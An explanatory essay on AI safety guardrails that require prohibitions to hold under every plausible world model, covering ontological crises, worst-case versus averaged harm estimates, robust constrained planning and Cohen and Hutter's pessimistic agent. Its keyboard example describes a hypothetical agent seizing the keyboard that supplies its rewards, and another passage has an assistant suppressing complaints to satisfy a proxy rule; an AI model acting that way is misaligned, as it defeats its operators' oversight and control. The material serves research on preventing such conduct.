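# Requiring prohibitions to hold under every plausible world model

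## World models, prohibitions and three ways to combine models

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as answering customers, editing files or moving money, in pursuit of a goal. The people who deploy one usually want *prohibitions*, rules that forbid certain acts no matter what the agent would gain by them. To obey a prohibition, the agent (or a separate program that checks its actions) has to predict whether an action would break it. The prediction comes from a *world model*, a hypothesis about how the world behaves. World models can be wrong, and they change as evidence comes in, so one proposal in AI safety research is to allow an action only if it respects the prohibition under every world model that the evidence leaves plausible.

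Planning against a worst case is older than AI safety. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, were publishing methods for it in the 1990s. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied the idea to failures that designers cannot specify in advance. They argue that designers could hard-code an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could list them all, but that nobody can do so in a complex enough environment. Their agent instead keeps many hypotheses about the world and plans for the worst of the credible ones.

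### What a world model is

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reports that researchers use it for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. It defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Work on prohibitions needs a narrower definition, in which a world model is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the agent's next observation, given its current action and everything that has happened so far. Cohen and Hutter let these probabilities depend on the entire history because a complex environment hardly ever returns to exactly the same state.

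An agent can learn a world model without being designed to have one. According to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and an outsider can extract an approximation of that model from the agent's choices. So an agent without an explicit planner probably still has a world model in the relevant sense. But the theorem is about how the environment moves from one state to the next, and a prohibition may concern something that never appears as an observable state.

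### How a prohibition loses its force

Every world model describes the world in some vocabulary, and the model's *ontology* is the kinds of things and properties in that vocabulary. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that designers who write a goal by hand use the vocabulary of the agent's current model, which the agent may later replace. His example is an agent whose task is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its classical physics lets it work out the temperature from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, which would leave the goal with nothing to refer to.

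A prohibition can fail in the same way, and the failure is harder to notice. For example, an online shop's AI assistant writes to customers under the rule "do not give the user a false belief". It drafts the message "Only two left at this price". The sentence is true, but another batch goes on sale tomorrow for a few cents more. Whether the message breaks the rule depends on what customers come to believe when they read it. The risk is small if they read it literally, but large if they take it as a warning that the item is about to run out.

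Suppose a world model describes people purely in terms of stimulus and response, such as how much a given kind of text raises the chance of a purchase within the hour. The model doesn't represent beliefs, so nothing it can describe counts as "the customer has a false belief", and the probability of a violation under this model is 0.

The probability would be 0 for an outright lie too. An agent that judged its messages by this model alone could write anything, even though no one had lifted the rule and the agent had perhaps only improved its sales forecasts. The entry is 0 because a program that compares a probability with a limit needs a number, and the probabilities of all the states in which the customer holds a false belief add up to 0 when there are no such states. One could argue that "undefined" would be more accurate, and that is closer to how de Blanc describes the problem.

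More data may not help. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures, a point W. V. Quine made popular and the starting point of *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). If the stimulus-and-response model forecasts clicks, purchases and complaints just as well as a model with beliefs in it, no amount of shop data will count against it. The shop can't look at the beliefs directly either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) classes agents' beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so people can generally only infer their probability. Wentworth and Lorell also stress that in practice people, and apparently neural networks, converge on many of the same concepts, which is reassuring but far from a guarantee.

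The rule could be stated in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts, but the agent could then obey the rule without avoiding the harm it was meant to prevent. If the shop's rule became "do not receive complaints about misleading messages", an assistant could obey it by making it harder to complain. De Blanc considers defining goals in general this way and finds it unsatisfactory, because designers care about the world and any signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

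### One message, three models

Suppose the shop has three world models and is not certain which is right. To compare them, it needs a common quantity. The *harm variable* H equals 1 if the message leaves the customer with a false belief and 0 if it does not. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variable of this kind, which can represent any yes-or-no event as long as each model gives it a probability. The shop also needs a *guardrail*, a check that can block an action before the agent carries it out, and a *veto threshold* C, the highest probability of harm at which the guardrail still allows an action, here 0.05.

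The models are not equally credible. Each has a *prior*, its probability before any evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed evidence under that model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled value is the model's *posterior*. Suppose the priors of M1, M2 and M3 are 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24, and customers' behaviour so far has been equally probable under M1 and M2 but one-sixth as probable under M3. The products are then in the proportion 0.48 to 0.28 to 0.04, and dividing these by their sum, 0.80, gives the posteriors below.

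| Model | How it describes customers | Prior | Posterior | Probability that H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | They have beliefs and read messages literally | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| M2 | Stimulus and response, no beliefs | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0 |
| M3 | They have beliefs and read between the lines | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

M1 and M2 predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same after the evidence as it was in the prior.

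### The most permissive model, the average and the worst case

Under the most permissive model, the message has a harm probability of 0, so the agent sends it. Nobody defends this as a safety rule, but an agent under pressure to sell roughly follows it when it can choose which plausible model to judge itself by. The same optimism can be useful for encouraging exploration. Cohen and Hutter based their agent on an earlier one that acted on the best case among its models for that reason, but they replaced the maximum over models with a minimum.

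The posterior average weights each model's harm probability by its posterior:

0.60 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.012 + 0 + 0.035 = 0.047

The average of 0.047 is just under the 0.05 threshold, so the message is sent. M3 accounts for most of the total even though it holds only a twentieth of the posterior. The message would be blocked without M2, because the other two models would then share the whole posterior and the average would be 0.047 / 0.65, or about 0.072. M2 cannot represent what the rule forbids, yet its 0 is counted as a judgment that the message is harmless, and the more weight M2 gains, the lower the average goes.

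The worst-case rule takes the highest harm probability among the models under consideration. Here that is M3's 0.70, so the guardrail blocks the message. M2's zero does not affect the result.

Bengio and colleagues motivate the worst-case rule with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging amounts to a vote with equal weights, and the vote goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority about harm. Going by whichever member predicts the most harm is safe whoever is right, because the true probability cannot be higher than the highest on the committee. The drawback is that, if M1 is the true model, the shop has held back a message with a 2 per cent chance of misleading anyone.

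Some researchers still defend averaging. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail based on a single averaged prediction of how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm compared with withholding it. They expect a hazardous reading to shift the average towards withholding on its own. In the shop example, M3 raises the average from about 0.013 to 0.047, which is not enough. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also keep the average but change what goes into it. Their agent only receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its models allow for a very large loss, so even a small probability of that loss lowers the average and makes the agent wary of anything new. An average can be very cautious when the possible loss is that large, but when a plain probability of harm is compared with a threshold, a minority model that predicts harm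 can be outweighed by the others.

### Which models count as plausible

If the worst-case rule applied to every conceivable model, it would block every action, because someone can always invent a model in which the action ends badly. The rule therefore needs a *plausible set*, the models whose posterior probability passes a stated cut-off. Two cut-offs are common in this literature.

Cohen and Hutter use a coverage cut-off β. They add models to the plausible set in descending order of posterior, stopping as soon as the total is greater than β. With β = 0.90, the total is 0.60 after M1 and 0.95 after M2, so the plausible set is M1 and M2. The worst harm probability in that set is 0.02, and the message goes out. With β = 0.95, the total after M2 equals β but does not exceed it, so M3 is included and the guardrail blocks the message. In Cohen and Hutter's terms, the shop is 90% pessimistic with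 the first cut-off and 95% pessimistic with the second.

The relative cut-off α comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), where the models are guesses about a person whom the agent imitates. Bengio and colleagues apply it to theories of the world. The rule keeps a model if its posterior is at least α times the summed posterior of itself and all the models ranked above it. For M3 that sum is 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 1, so M3 is kept only if α is at most 0.05. With α = 0.1, M3 is excluded and the guardrail allows the message. With α = 0.05, M3 is just included and the guardrail blocks the message. M2 is kept in both cases, since 0.35 is far more than a tenth of 0.95. The guardrail becomes more cautious as β rises and as α falls.

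The two cut-offs can disagree. Suppose M3 is split into ten slightly different variants, each with posterior 0.005 and a harm probability of 0.70. At β = 0.95, the first variant in the ranking is still included because the total has to exceed 0.95, so the guardrail blocks the message. At α = 0.05, every variant fails (the first would need a posterior of 0.05 × 0.955, about 0.048), so the message goes out. Splitting M3 changes nothing about the customers, so the verdict can depend on how finely someone has divided the hypotheses. Where the list of hypotheses comes from is a separate and larger difficulty.

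### A floor under the true model

The worst-case rule protects the customer only if the plausible set contains the true model, or one at least as pessimistic about the message. Bengio and colleagues show that if observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two models on the list are the same distribution, the posterior of the true model approaches 1, so the true model would eventually be in the plausible set. An agent's observations don't meet the first condition, because its actions affect what it sees next. A shop assistant that never sends "only two left" messages never finds out how customers react to them, so two models that differ only on that point keep the same relative weights forever.

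Without independence, there is still a lower bound on the posterior of the true model. Let δ be the probability of failure the designers will accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the run. With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0005.

Bengio and colleagues explain the floor with a share price equal to 1 divided by the true model's posterior. At a posterior of 0.01 the price is 100, and at the floor of 0.0005 it is 2,000, twenty times as much. The expected next price is never higher than the current price, so the share is at best a fair bet for the buyer.

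Each new observation multiplies the price by the observation's average probability across all the models, divided by its probability under the true model. Because the observations come from the true model, the expected value of this ratio weights each possible observation by its probability under the true model, which cancels the denominator. The expected value is therefore the sum of the averaged probabilities over all possible observations, which cannot exceed 1.

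Suppose an investor buys one share at 100 and plans to sell if it ever reaches 2,000. If the chance of that were more than 1 in 20, the plan would bring in more than 100 on average, but nobody can expect to profit from a fair price. So the chance is at most 0.05. Since a price of 2,000 corresponds to a posterior of 0.0005, the posterior never falls below 0.0005 with probability at least 0.95. The general result is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

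The floor is also about as high as it could be, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows with these numbers. The true model has prior 0.01 and gives the first observation a 0.05 chance of being "yes". The only other model has prior 0.99 and gives "yes" probability 1, and the two models agree about everything after that. If the answer is "yes", the true model's posterior drops to 0.0005 / 0.9905, about 0.000505, and stays there permanently. If the answer is "no", the other model is ruled out and the true model's posterior rises to 1. The reciprocal of the posterior therefore goes from 100 to either 1,981 or 1, and its expected value is 0.05 × 1,981 + 0.95 × 1 = 100, the same as before the observation.

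Designers can use the floor to set the cut-offs. A model with a posterior of at least α always passes the α test, because α is multiplied by a running total that never exceeds 1. Any α below 0.0005 therefore keeps this true model in the plausible set for the whole run with probability at least 0.95. In general, the probability is at least 1 − α / prior. The corresponding β is 0.9995, since the models left out then have a combined posterior below 0.0005. The α = 0.05 that was enough to bring in M3 gives no guarantee here, because 1 − 0.05 / 0.01 is −4. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, and add that designers will have to estimate that prior because they don't know which candidate is true. If the estimate is too high, α will be too high and the stated δ will be wrong.

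### Realizability

A floor of δ times the prior is useless if the prior is zero. The Bayesian guarantees all depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true model is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Cohen and Hutter assume it, and Ebtekar and Cohen define their agent so that its list includes the true environment with a positive weight.

The assumption is easy to meet in principle. Cohen and Hutter point to the set of all world models that a computer program can approximate in a certain technical sense. The set is countable, so every member can have a positive prior, and they consider it large enough to make the assumption innocuous. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues make a similar appeal to the generality of natural language, mathematics and computer code. But nobody can calculate a posterior over such a large set, and there is no similar reason to think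 that a list short enough to calculate with is complete. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe doing without a single model that gets everything right as an open problem. The shop's list of three is far from complete. Human beings don't exactly match M1, M2 or M3, so strictly speaking the floor does not apply to the list.

If the list of models omits the true one, the worst case over the plausible set can understate the probability of harm. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list has only two models, one in which heads has probability 0.7 and one in which it has probability 0.3, each with prior one half. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 model by 7/3, and every tail divides them by the same amount, so the posterior depends only on how far heads are ahead of tails. With a fair coin, that lead wanders up and down without limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that,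 for lists of this form, the posterior never settles but repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty in one wrong model and then in the other. Suppose tails is the harmful outcome. A lead of four heads puts 0.97 of the posterior on the 0.7 model, and at β = 0.95 or α = 0.05 the plausible set then contains only that model. The worst-case probability of tails over the set is therefore 0.3, while the true probability is 0.5.

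## Robust planning in Markov decision processes

Robust planning applies the worst-case rule to a simpler kind of world model, the *Markov decision process*. It has fixed lists of states and actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every next state (the *transition probabilities*) and a number, the *reward*, for each move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

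In practice a planner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and a policy that is best for the estimate can do badly if the true probabilities are slightly different. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the estimate with an *uncertainty set*, which contains all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected total reward under the worst member of the set, as if playing a game against an opponent, "nature", that picks the member worst for the agent. If the set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true probabilities, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the policy's expected total reward is no lower than its worst-case value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the approach back to 1973. Infra-Bayesianism, a much more recent theory, also plans for the worst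 case over sets of probability distributions.

A courier has to get past a frozen lake every day. Driving round it earns 1. Driving across earns 3, minus 20 if the ice gives way, which happens with probability p. A crossing is therefore worth 3 − 20p on average, which is more than going round only if p is below 0.10. The best estimate of p is 0.05, but the data allow anything from 0.01 to 0.20. At the estimate, crossing is worth 2, twice as much as going round. At p = 0.20 it is worth −1, so the robust plan is to go round.

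When decisions follow on from one another, the *robust Bellman equation* makes the same comparison with the future included:

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s') \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s') \right]$$

Here v(s) is the value of state s, the expected discounted total reward that the agent can guarantee from there. The set under the minimum contains the plausible transition probabilities for action a in state s. For each action, the minimum is the lowest expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state under any of these probabilities. The agent takes the action with the highest minimum.

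Since v is on both sides, a computer starts with a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. The courier's problem has only one state, because every morning starts at the same lake. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of 0, the value rises through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 towards 10, the discounted total from going round every day. A courier who trusted the estimate would expect 20 from crossing every day, but would get −10 if p were 0.20.

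### Worst outcomes and worst models

Early worst-case methods in reinforcement learning were more extreme than this. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm for finding the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, where the worst case is the worst possible outcome, however improbable. For the courier, a crossing would then score 3 − 20 = −17 whether p was 0.20 or one in a million. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example of Heger's that shows the appeal of this approach. Two policies earn 311 and 310 on average, plus a small term that is the same for both. The first can earn as little as 44, while the second never earns less than 310, so giving up 1 on average raises the worst result by 266.

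Heger's algorithm keeps a score for each action in each state and only lowers it, so a single unlucky outcome can reduce the score permanently. In 2003 Gaskett tested the algorithm in a cliff world, a small grid with a dangerous edge, where chance affected the moves. According to García and Fernández, he found that this extreme pessimism could do more harm than good, and the agent never reached its goal. Gaskett's compromise mixed the value of the best next action with that of the worst. With equal weights, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's algorithm, but the agent sometimes reached the goal.

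One toy environment can't show how much pessimism is too much, but in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) had already judged the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Heger had suggested a softer version that ignores results below a chosen probability. This resembles the cut-offs that exclude very improbable models from the plausible set.

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) apply the worst case to the model instead of the outcome. They assume the least favorable value of p in the plausible range, but whether the ice breaks today is still a matter of chance. The amount of caution then depends on how wide a range the evidence leaves open. If more data narrowed the range to between 0.03 and 0.08, a crossing would be worth at least 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, and the robust courier would cross. Under Heger's criterion the courier would never cross as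 long as p was above zero, however good the data. Gaskett's finding therefore applies mainly to planning for worst outcomes, and carries over to worst models only when the uncertainty set is so wide that it allows nearly anything.

### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst-case transition probabilities separately for every state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set contains every combination of those probabilities, just as a rectangle contains every pairing of a width from one range with a height from another. Researchers call such sets *rectangular*. A looser version requires this only across states, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Rectangularity is a natural assumption when someone has estimated the transition probabilities for each state and action from separate data.

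It is much less natural when the members of the set are theories about the world. Suppose exactly one of two buttons works and nobody knows which. The working button leads to a good state with reward 1, and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0. The agent then returns to the buttons. There are two models, one for each button. The agent can press a button at random once, see what happens, and use the working button from then on. By Grand-Clément's formulas for this example, that policy has a value of about 4.29 in both models when γ = 0.9, while the best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time and gets 2.37.

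In a rectangular version of the set, each button can fail to work regardless of whether the other does. The set then includes a model in which neither button works, and the worst-case value of every policy falls to 0, although nobody thought that model was possible. For the online shop, a rectangular set would likewise include customers who read one message literally and look for implied meaning in the next, in whichever order is worse for the shop. Adding these combined models can't make the agent less cautious, since the minimum over a larger set is never higher, but it ignores the knowledge that one of the original theories is right.

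With sets of this kind, the agent also has no reason to remember the past. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes, crediting the two papers of 2005, that a policy based only on the current state does as well as any other. This makes planning simpler, but it also means the agent gets no credit for trying something harmless to find out which theory is true, as a person would with the two buttons.

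Designers accept all this because rectangularity makes the problem easier to solve. The Bellman equation works one state at a time, so nature's choice in one state must not restrict its choices in others. Grand-Clément proves that this method is valid for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. Without rectangularity the problem is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the cases grow. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), this is true even for convex sets, which usually make optimisation easier.

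Even working out the worst case for a fixed policy can be this hard. Grand-Clément's proof starts from the classic puzzle of deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. The map becomes a decision process in which the agent makes no choices and earns 1 whenever it is at home. Nature chooses the probabilities of taking each street, and tries to keep the agent away from home. The probabilities of arriving at each junction must also add up to 1, which ties nature's choices at different junctions together. With N junctions, the total discounted reward is at least 1/(1 − γ^N), and nature can reach that minimum only if the round trip exists. A quick way of finding the worst case would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

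*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that policy iteration, a standard algorithm, efficiently solves robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty sets in which each transition probability may be off by up to a fixed amount. Problems in which the uncertainty links one state with another are still difficult. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls them "very unwieldy" because repeatedly applying a Bellman equation no longer leads to the answer.

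### Cost limits that hold in every model

So far the danger has been counted in the reward, where a large enough gain can outweigh it. If a crossing earned 30, it would be worth at least 30 − 4 = 26 in every plausible model, and the robust courier would drive across the ice every day. A prohibition should hold whatever the agent would gain, so it works better as a separate limit. Suppose the courier may not take any route whose probability of failure exceeds 0.10 in some plausible model. The estimate of 0.05 is within the limit, but the plausible values go up to 0.20, so the rule excludes the crossing however much it would earn.

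The goal in a *robust constrained* Markov decision process is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that keep within a cost limit in every model of the set. The cost is usually an expected discounted total, so the limit is softer than a rule that something must never happen. With γ = 0.9, a violation a hundred steps from now counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of one today. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) uses the long-run average cost instead, which removes the discount, but a single disaster has no effect on an average over an endless run.

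Robust planning is harder with a limit on cost than without one, because the worst model for the reward and the worst model for the cost can be different. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and two actions, which can be pictured as a machine that needs inspections. The machine earns 1 in every period that it runs. The operator can let it run or call an inspector, who comes with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. An inspection takes up the next period, in which the machine earns nothing. A rule requires a minimum amount of inspection. The worst model for earnings is the one where the inspector comes with probability 0.75, while the worst model for meeting the rule is the one where that probability is 0.25.

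When there is only one model, the usual method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to how far it falls short of the limit. At the right penalty rate, the agent keeps to the limit without losing more reward than necessary, a property called *strong duality*. Strong duality fails in the machine example. Let the discount factor be 0.5 and the required discounted total of inspections 0.2. The operator does best by calling the inspector in eight out of nine running periods, which gives worst-case earnings of 1.5, but no penalty rate produces this policy. Below a rate of about 2.45, the best response is never to call, which breaks the rule, and above it the best response is always to call, which earns only 1.45. If the inspector's probability were known exactly, one penalty rate would make every frequency of calling equally good, including the right one.

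The operator could get round this by choosing at random, once at the start, either always to call (with probability 0.9) or never to call. That satisfies the rule on average and earns 1.51, but it leaves one machine in ten never inspected, which the rule's author presumably did not intend. The loss from using prices is small in this example, and Ma and colleagues note that price-based algorithms might still reach the best policy. However, the example shows that the general guarantee those algorithms relied on does not hold.

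Their own algorithm uses no Lagrange multipliers. In each round it estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of every constraint. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm spends the round improving that constraint. If every constraint is satisfied within the tolerance but the reward is below the best level reached so far, it improves the reward. Otherwise it records the policy and raises that level. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A rival method by Kitamura and colleagues (2025) needs about sixteen times as many rounds to halve its error, but it converges exactly.

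The algorithm from Ma and colleagues falls short of the optimum by an amount that grows with the width of the uncertainty set. They left this term out of the first version of their proof and added it after a discussion during review. The tolerance on the constraints contains a similar term, so the theorem allows larger breaches when the world is more uncertain, which is awkward for a safety rule. Designers could compensate by setting a stricter limit if they knew how large the term was.

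Ma and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 4 × 6 grid with a short path to the target past some forbidden blocks and a longer, safer one. The reward was 1 for reaching the target, with a penalty of 1 for landing on a forbidden block and 0.1 for every other step. The constraint counted each forbidden block and each step off the grid as 1, and the discounted total had to stay below 0.2. The algorithm trained on a grid where every move went as intended, and the test grid was slippery. The robust algorithm stayed within the limit in the worst case, while a non-robust predecessor could exceed it. A 24-square grid is much simpler than the settings in which people worry about prohibitions, but it shows the failure the method is meant to prevent, where a path that is safe in training becomes unsafe on a slippery floor.

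*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) handles the two worst models by using separate adversaries for the reward and the constraint. It proves that the total lost reward and the total constraint violation both grow more slowly than the time spent learning, the first such result for constrained learning against adversarial dynamics. The average violation therefore tends to zero, but the total need not stop growing. If it grew with the square root of the number of attempts, a million attempts would produce about a thousand units of violation. That may be acceptable for a limit on wear or energy use, but not for a prohibition, which is meant to prevent each of those violations.

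### Having to see the failures first

Cohen and Hutter object that this whole line of work assumes too much knowledge. Robust planning requires approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities for every state and action. To learn these from experience, an agent has to explore everywhere, including every failure state that the robust policy is meant to avoid.

The courier's estimate of 0.05, with a range of 0.01 to 0.20, is roughly what one accident in twenty crossings, or two in forty, would give, so the caution rests on one or two vans having already gone through the ice. A run of 29 safe crossings would be evidence, at the usual 95 per cent level, that the accident probability p is below 0.10. But if p were exactly 0.10, a courier who set out to make 29 crossings would have a 95 per cent chance of going through the ice at least once.

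Other papers support the objection. García and Fernández describe a method that estimates the probability of ending in an error state, and point out that it has to visit such states repeatedly, including helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. The convergence proof from Ma and colleagues assumes that every policy, under its worst-case transitions, visits every state with at least some fixed probability. Meeting that assumption is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world the agent would have to keep visiting states it should avoid.

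A partial reply is that the uncertainty set can be wider for some transitions than for others. Grand-Clément suggests setting its width according to how often each transition has been observed. For an action that nobody has tried, the set can contain every possible distribution over next states, so the worst case is that the action leads to the worst state on the list. A robust agent would avoid the action without anyone having suffered the failure, but it would also avoid every harmless action that nobody had tried.

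Robust planning starts from a fixed list of states, which it can't supply itself. All the models in an uncertainty set share these states and differ only in the probabilities of moving between them. If a failure is missing from the states, it has no probability in any of the models, so the minimum over the set can't reflect it. The shop's stimulus-and-response model could not belong to the same set as a model that includes beliefs, because their states differ. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does not start from such a list, because its models can depend on the whole history and need no fixed states.

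## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent has finite sets of actions, observations and rewards, with each reward between 0 and 1. A *history* is the step-by-step record of all three so far. Each world model predicts both observations and rewards, and two models can disagree about the thousandth step because of something that happened on the third.

The class of models must be countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. It includes the true model, μ. The *value* of a policy under a model is the expected discounted total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

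### Choosing the best worst case

At each step the agent uses the coverage cut-off β to form its plausible set. For every policy it finds the lowest value under any model in the set, and it prefers the policy whose lowest value is highest:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} \; V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here ν is a model in the plausible set, and V is the value of policy π under ν. The same model must hold throughout a plan, so the set need not be rectangular, and the plan's value includes any benefit from finding out which model is right.

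Cohen and Hutter illustrate the effect with an agent whose operator enters its rewards at a keyboard in Oxford. One model of the rewards is that they reflect how satisfied the operators are. Another is that the reward is whatever number someone types at that keyboard. As long as nobody tampers with the keyboard, the two models fit the data about equally well. With made-up numbers, two possible plans compare like this:

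| Plan | Value if satisfaction counts (posterior 0.25) | Value if the keyboard counts (posterior 0.75) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job well | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Seize the keyboard | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

An agent that averages over the models seizes the keyboard. It might do so even if the average favored doing its job, because seizing it once would show which model is right. The pessimistic agent does its job at β = 0.9, when the plausible set contains both models, but seizes the keyboard at β = 0.7, when the set contains only the keyboard model.

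Cohen and Hutter call this an informal argument and add that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones. The argument assumes that the satisfaction model is in the set and that this model gives the takeover a low value. Their main theorem doesn't need either assumption.

### When the mentor takes over

Pessimism discourages experiments, so an agent acting alone might never find anything better than the first safe behavior it settles on. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a human or a policy already known to be safe, who chooses the action whenever the agent defers. The agent can't calculate what the mentor would do, so it keeps a second countable list of hypotheses about how the mentor chooses, and updates their posteriors only at the steps where the mentor has acted.

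To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its posterior. It calculates the value the sampled mentor would get in the sampled world, and the best worst-case value it could get by acting itself. It defers if the mentor's value is higher by more than a randomly drawn positive margin.

Suppose the drawn pair gives the mentor a value of 0.90 and the agent's best worst-case value is 0.70. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter suggest, the agent defers with probability 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. The agent is more likely to defer when the mentor's apparent advantage is larger, and because the margin can be arbitrarily small, it sometimes defers even when the advantage is tiny.

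The agent also defers to the mentor whenever its best worst-case value is exactly 0. For example, a model might match the true one for 999 steps and predict zero reward from step 1,000 onwards. The first 999 steps provide no evidence against it. If it is in the plausible set at step 1,000, every plan has a worst-case value of 0, so the mentor has to act. The reward that follows is above zero, which refutes the model, and the agent can carry on.

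That last step relies on Cohen and Hutter's assumption that the true rewards stay above some fixed positive number, which ensures that deferrals of this kind eventually stop. According to Cohen's online announcement of their paper, mistakenly giving a reward of 0 would undermine the performance results but not the safety result.

### Events as sets of histories

The safety theorem concerns *events*. An event E is a set of histories that each end with an action, and E happens when the agent takes an action that makes its history a member of the set. For the online shop, one event is "the assistant tells a customer that two items are left while the stock record shows fifty". Anyone with the history can check whether an event has happened.

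Cohen's most striking example is the event "everyone is probably about to be dead". The words "probably about to" are needed because the history up to the action must determine whether the event has happened, and that history doesn't include what follows the action. Similarly, a harm that leaves no trace in the agent's observations can be part of an event only as something probable given what the agent has seen.

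A program must be able to decide whether a history belongs to E. Cohen and Hutter set a limit on computing time and memory, and their model class contains every world model that a program can run within that limit. Checking E must take little enough time and memory that a model can do it at every step and stay within the limit. For example, if models may use any polynomial amount of time, E can be any event that a program can check in polynomial time. How large the limit must be for the class to include the real world is a separate question.

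### Why the agent does not cause an unprecedented event

For any event E that has not happened yet, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause it. The proof uses a model, μ_E, that is identical to the true model μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on.

The model μ_E is in the class. A program can produce it by running μ, checking at each step whether E has happened, and switching to zero rewards if it has. Since μ and the check both fit within the limit, so does the combination. Every model in the class has a positive prior, so μ_E does too.

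Until E happens, μ_E and μ give the same probability to everything the agent has seen, so the data can't separate them. The ratio of μ_E's posterior to μ's therefore stays at its prior value, c_E. If μ has a prior of 0.001 and c_E is also 0.001, then μ_E has a prior of one in a million, and its posterior remains one-thousandth of μ's until E happens.

With δ = 0.01, the lower bound on the posterior of μ is a hundredth of its prior, here 10⁻⁵. So with probability at least 0.99, the posterior of μ_E never drops below a thousandth of that bound, or 10⁻⁸, before E happens.

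Now let 1 − β be 10⁻⁸. The models outside the plausible set then together have less than 10⁻⁸ of the posterior. Since μ_E alone has at least that much, it stays in the plausible set until E happens.

With μ_E in the set, a plan that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any plan whose worst-case value is above 0. If there is no such plan, the best worst-case value is 0 and the mentor chooses the action. Either way, the agent itself does not cause E.

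Cohen and Hutter state the result for the agent's whole lifetime:

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The prior of the true model is w(μ). Since c_E is the prior of μ_E divided by w(μ), c_E w(μ) is the prior of μ_E. A prior of 10⁻⁶ and an accepted failure chance of 1 per cent give 1 − β = 10⁻⁸, as in the steps above. In Cohen and Hutter's terms, the agent has to be 99.999999% pessimistic.

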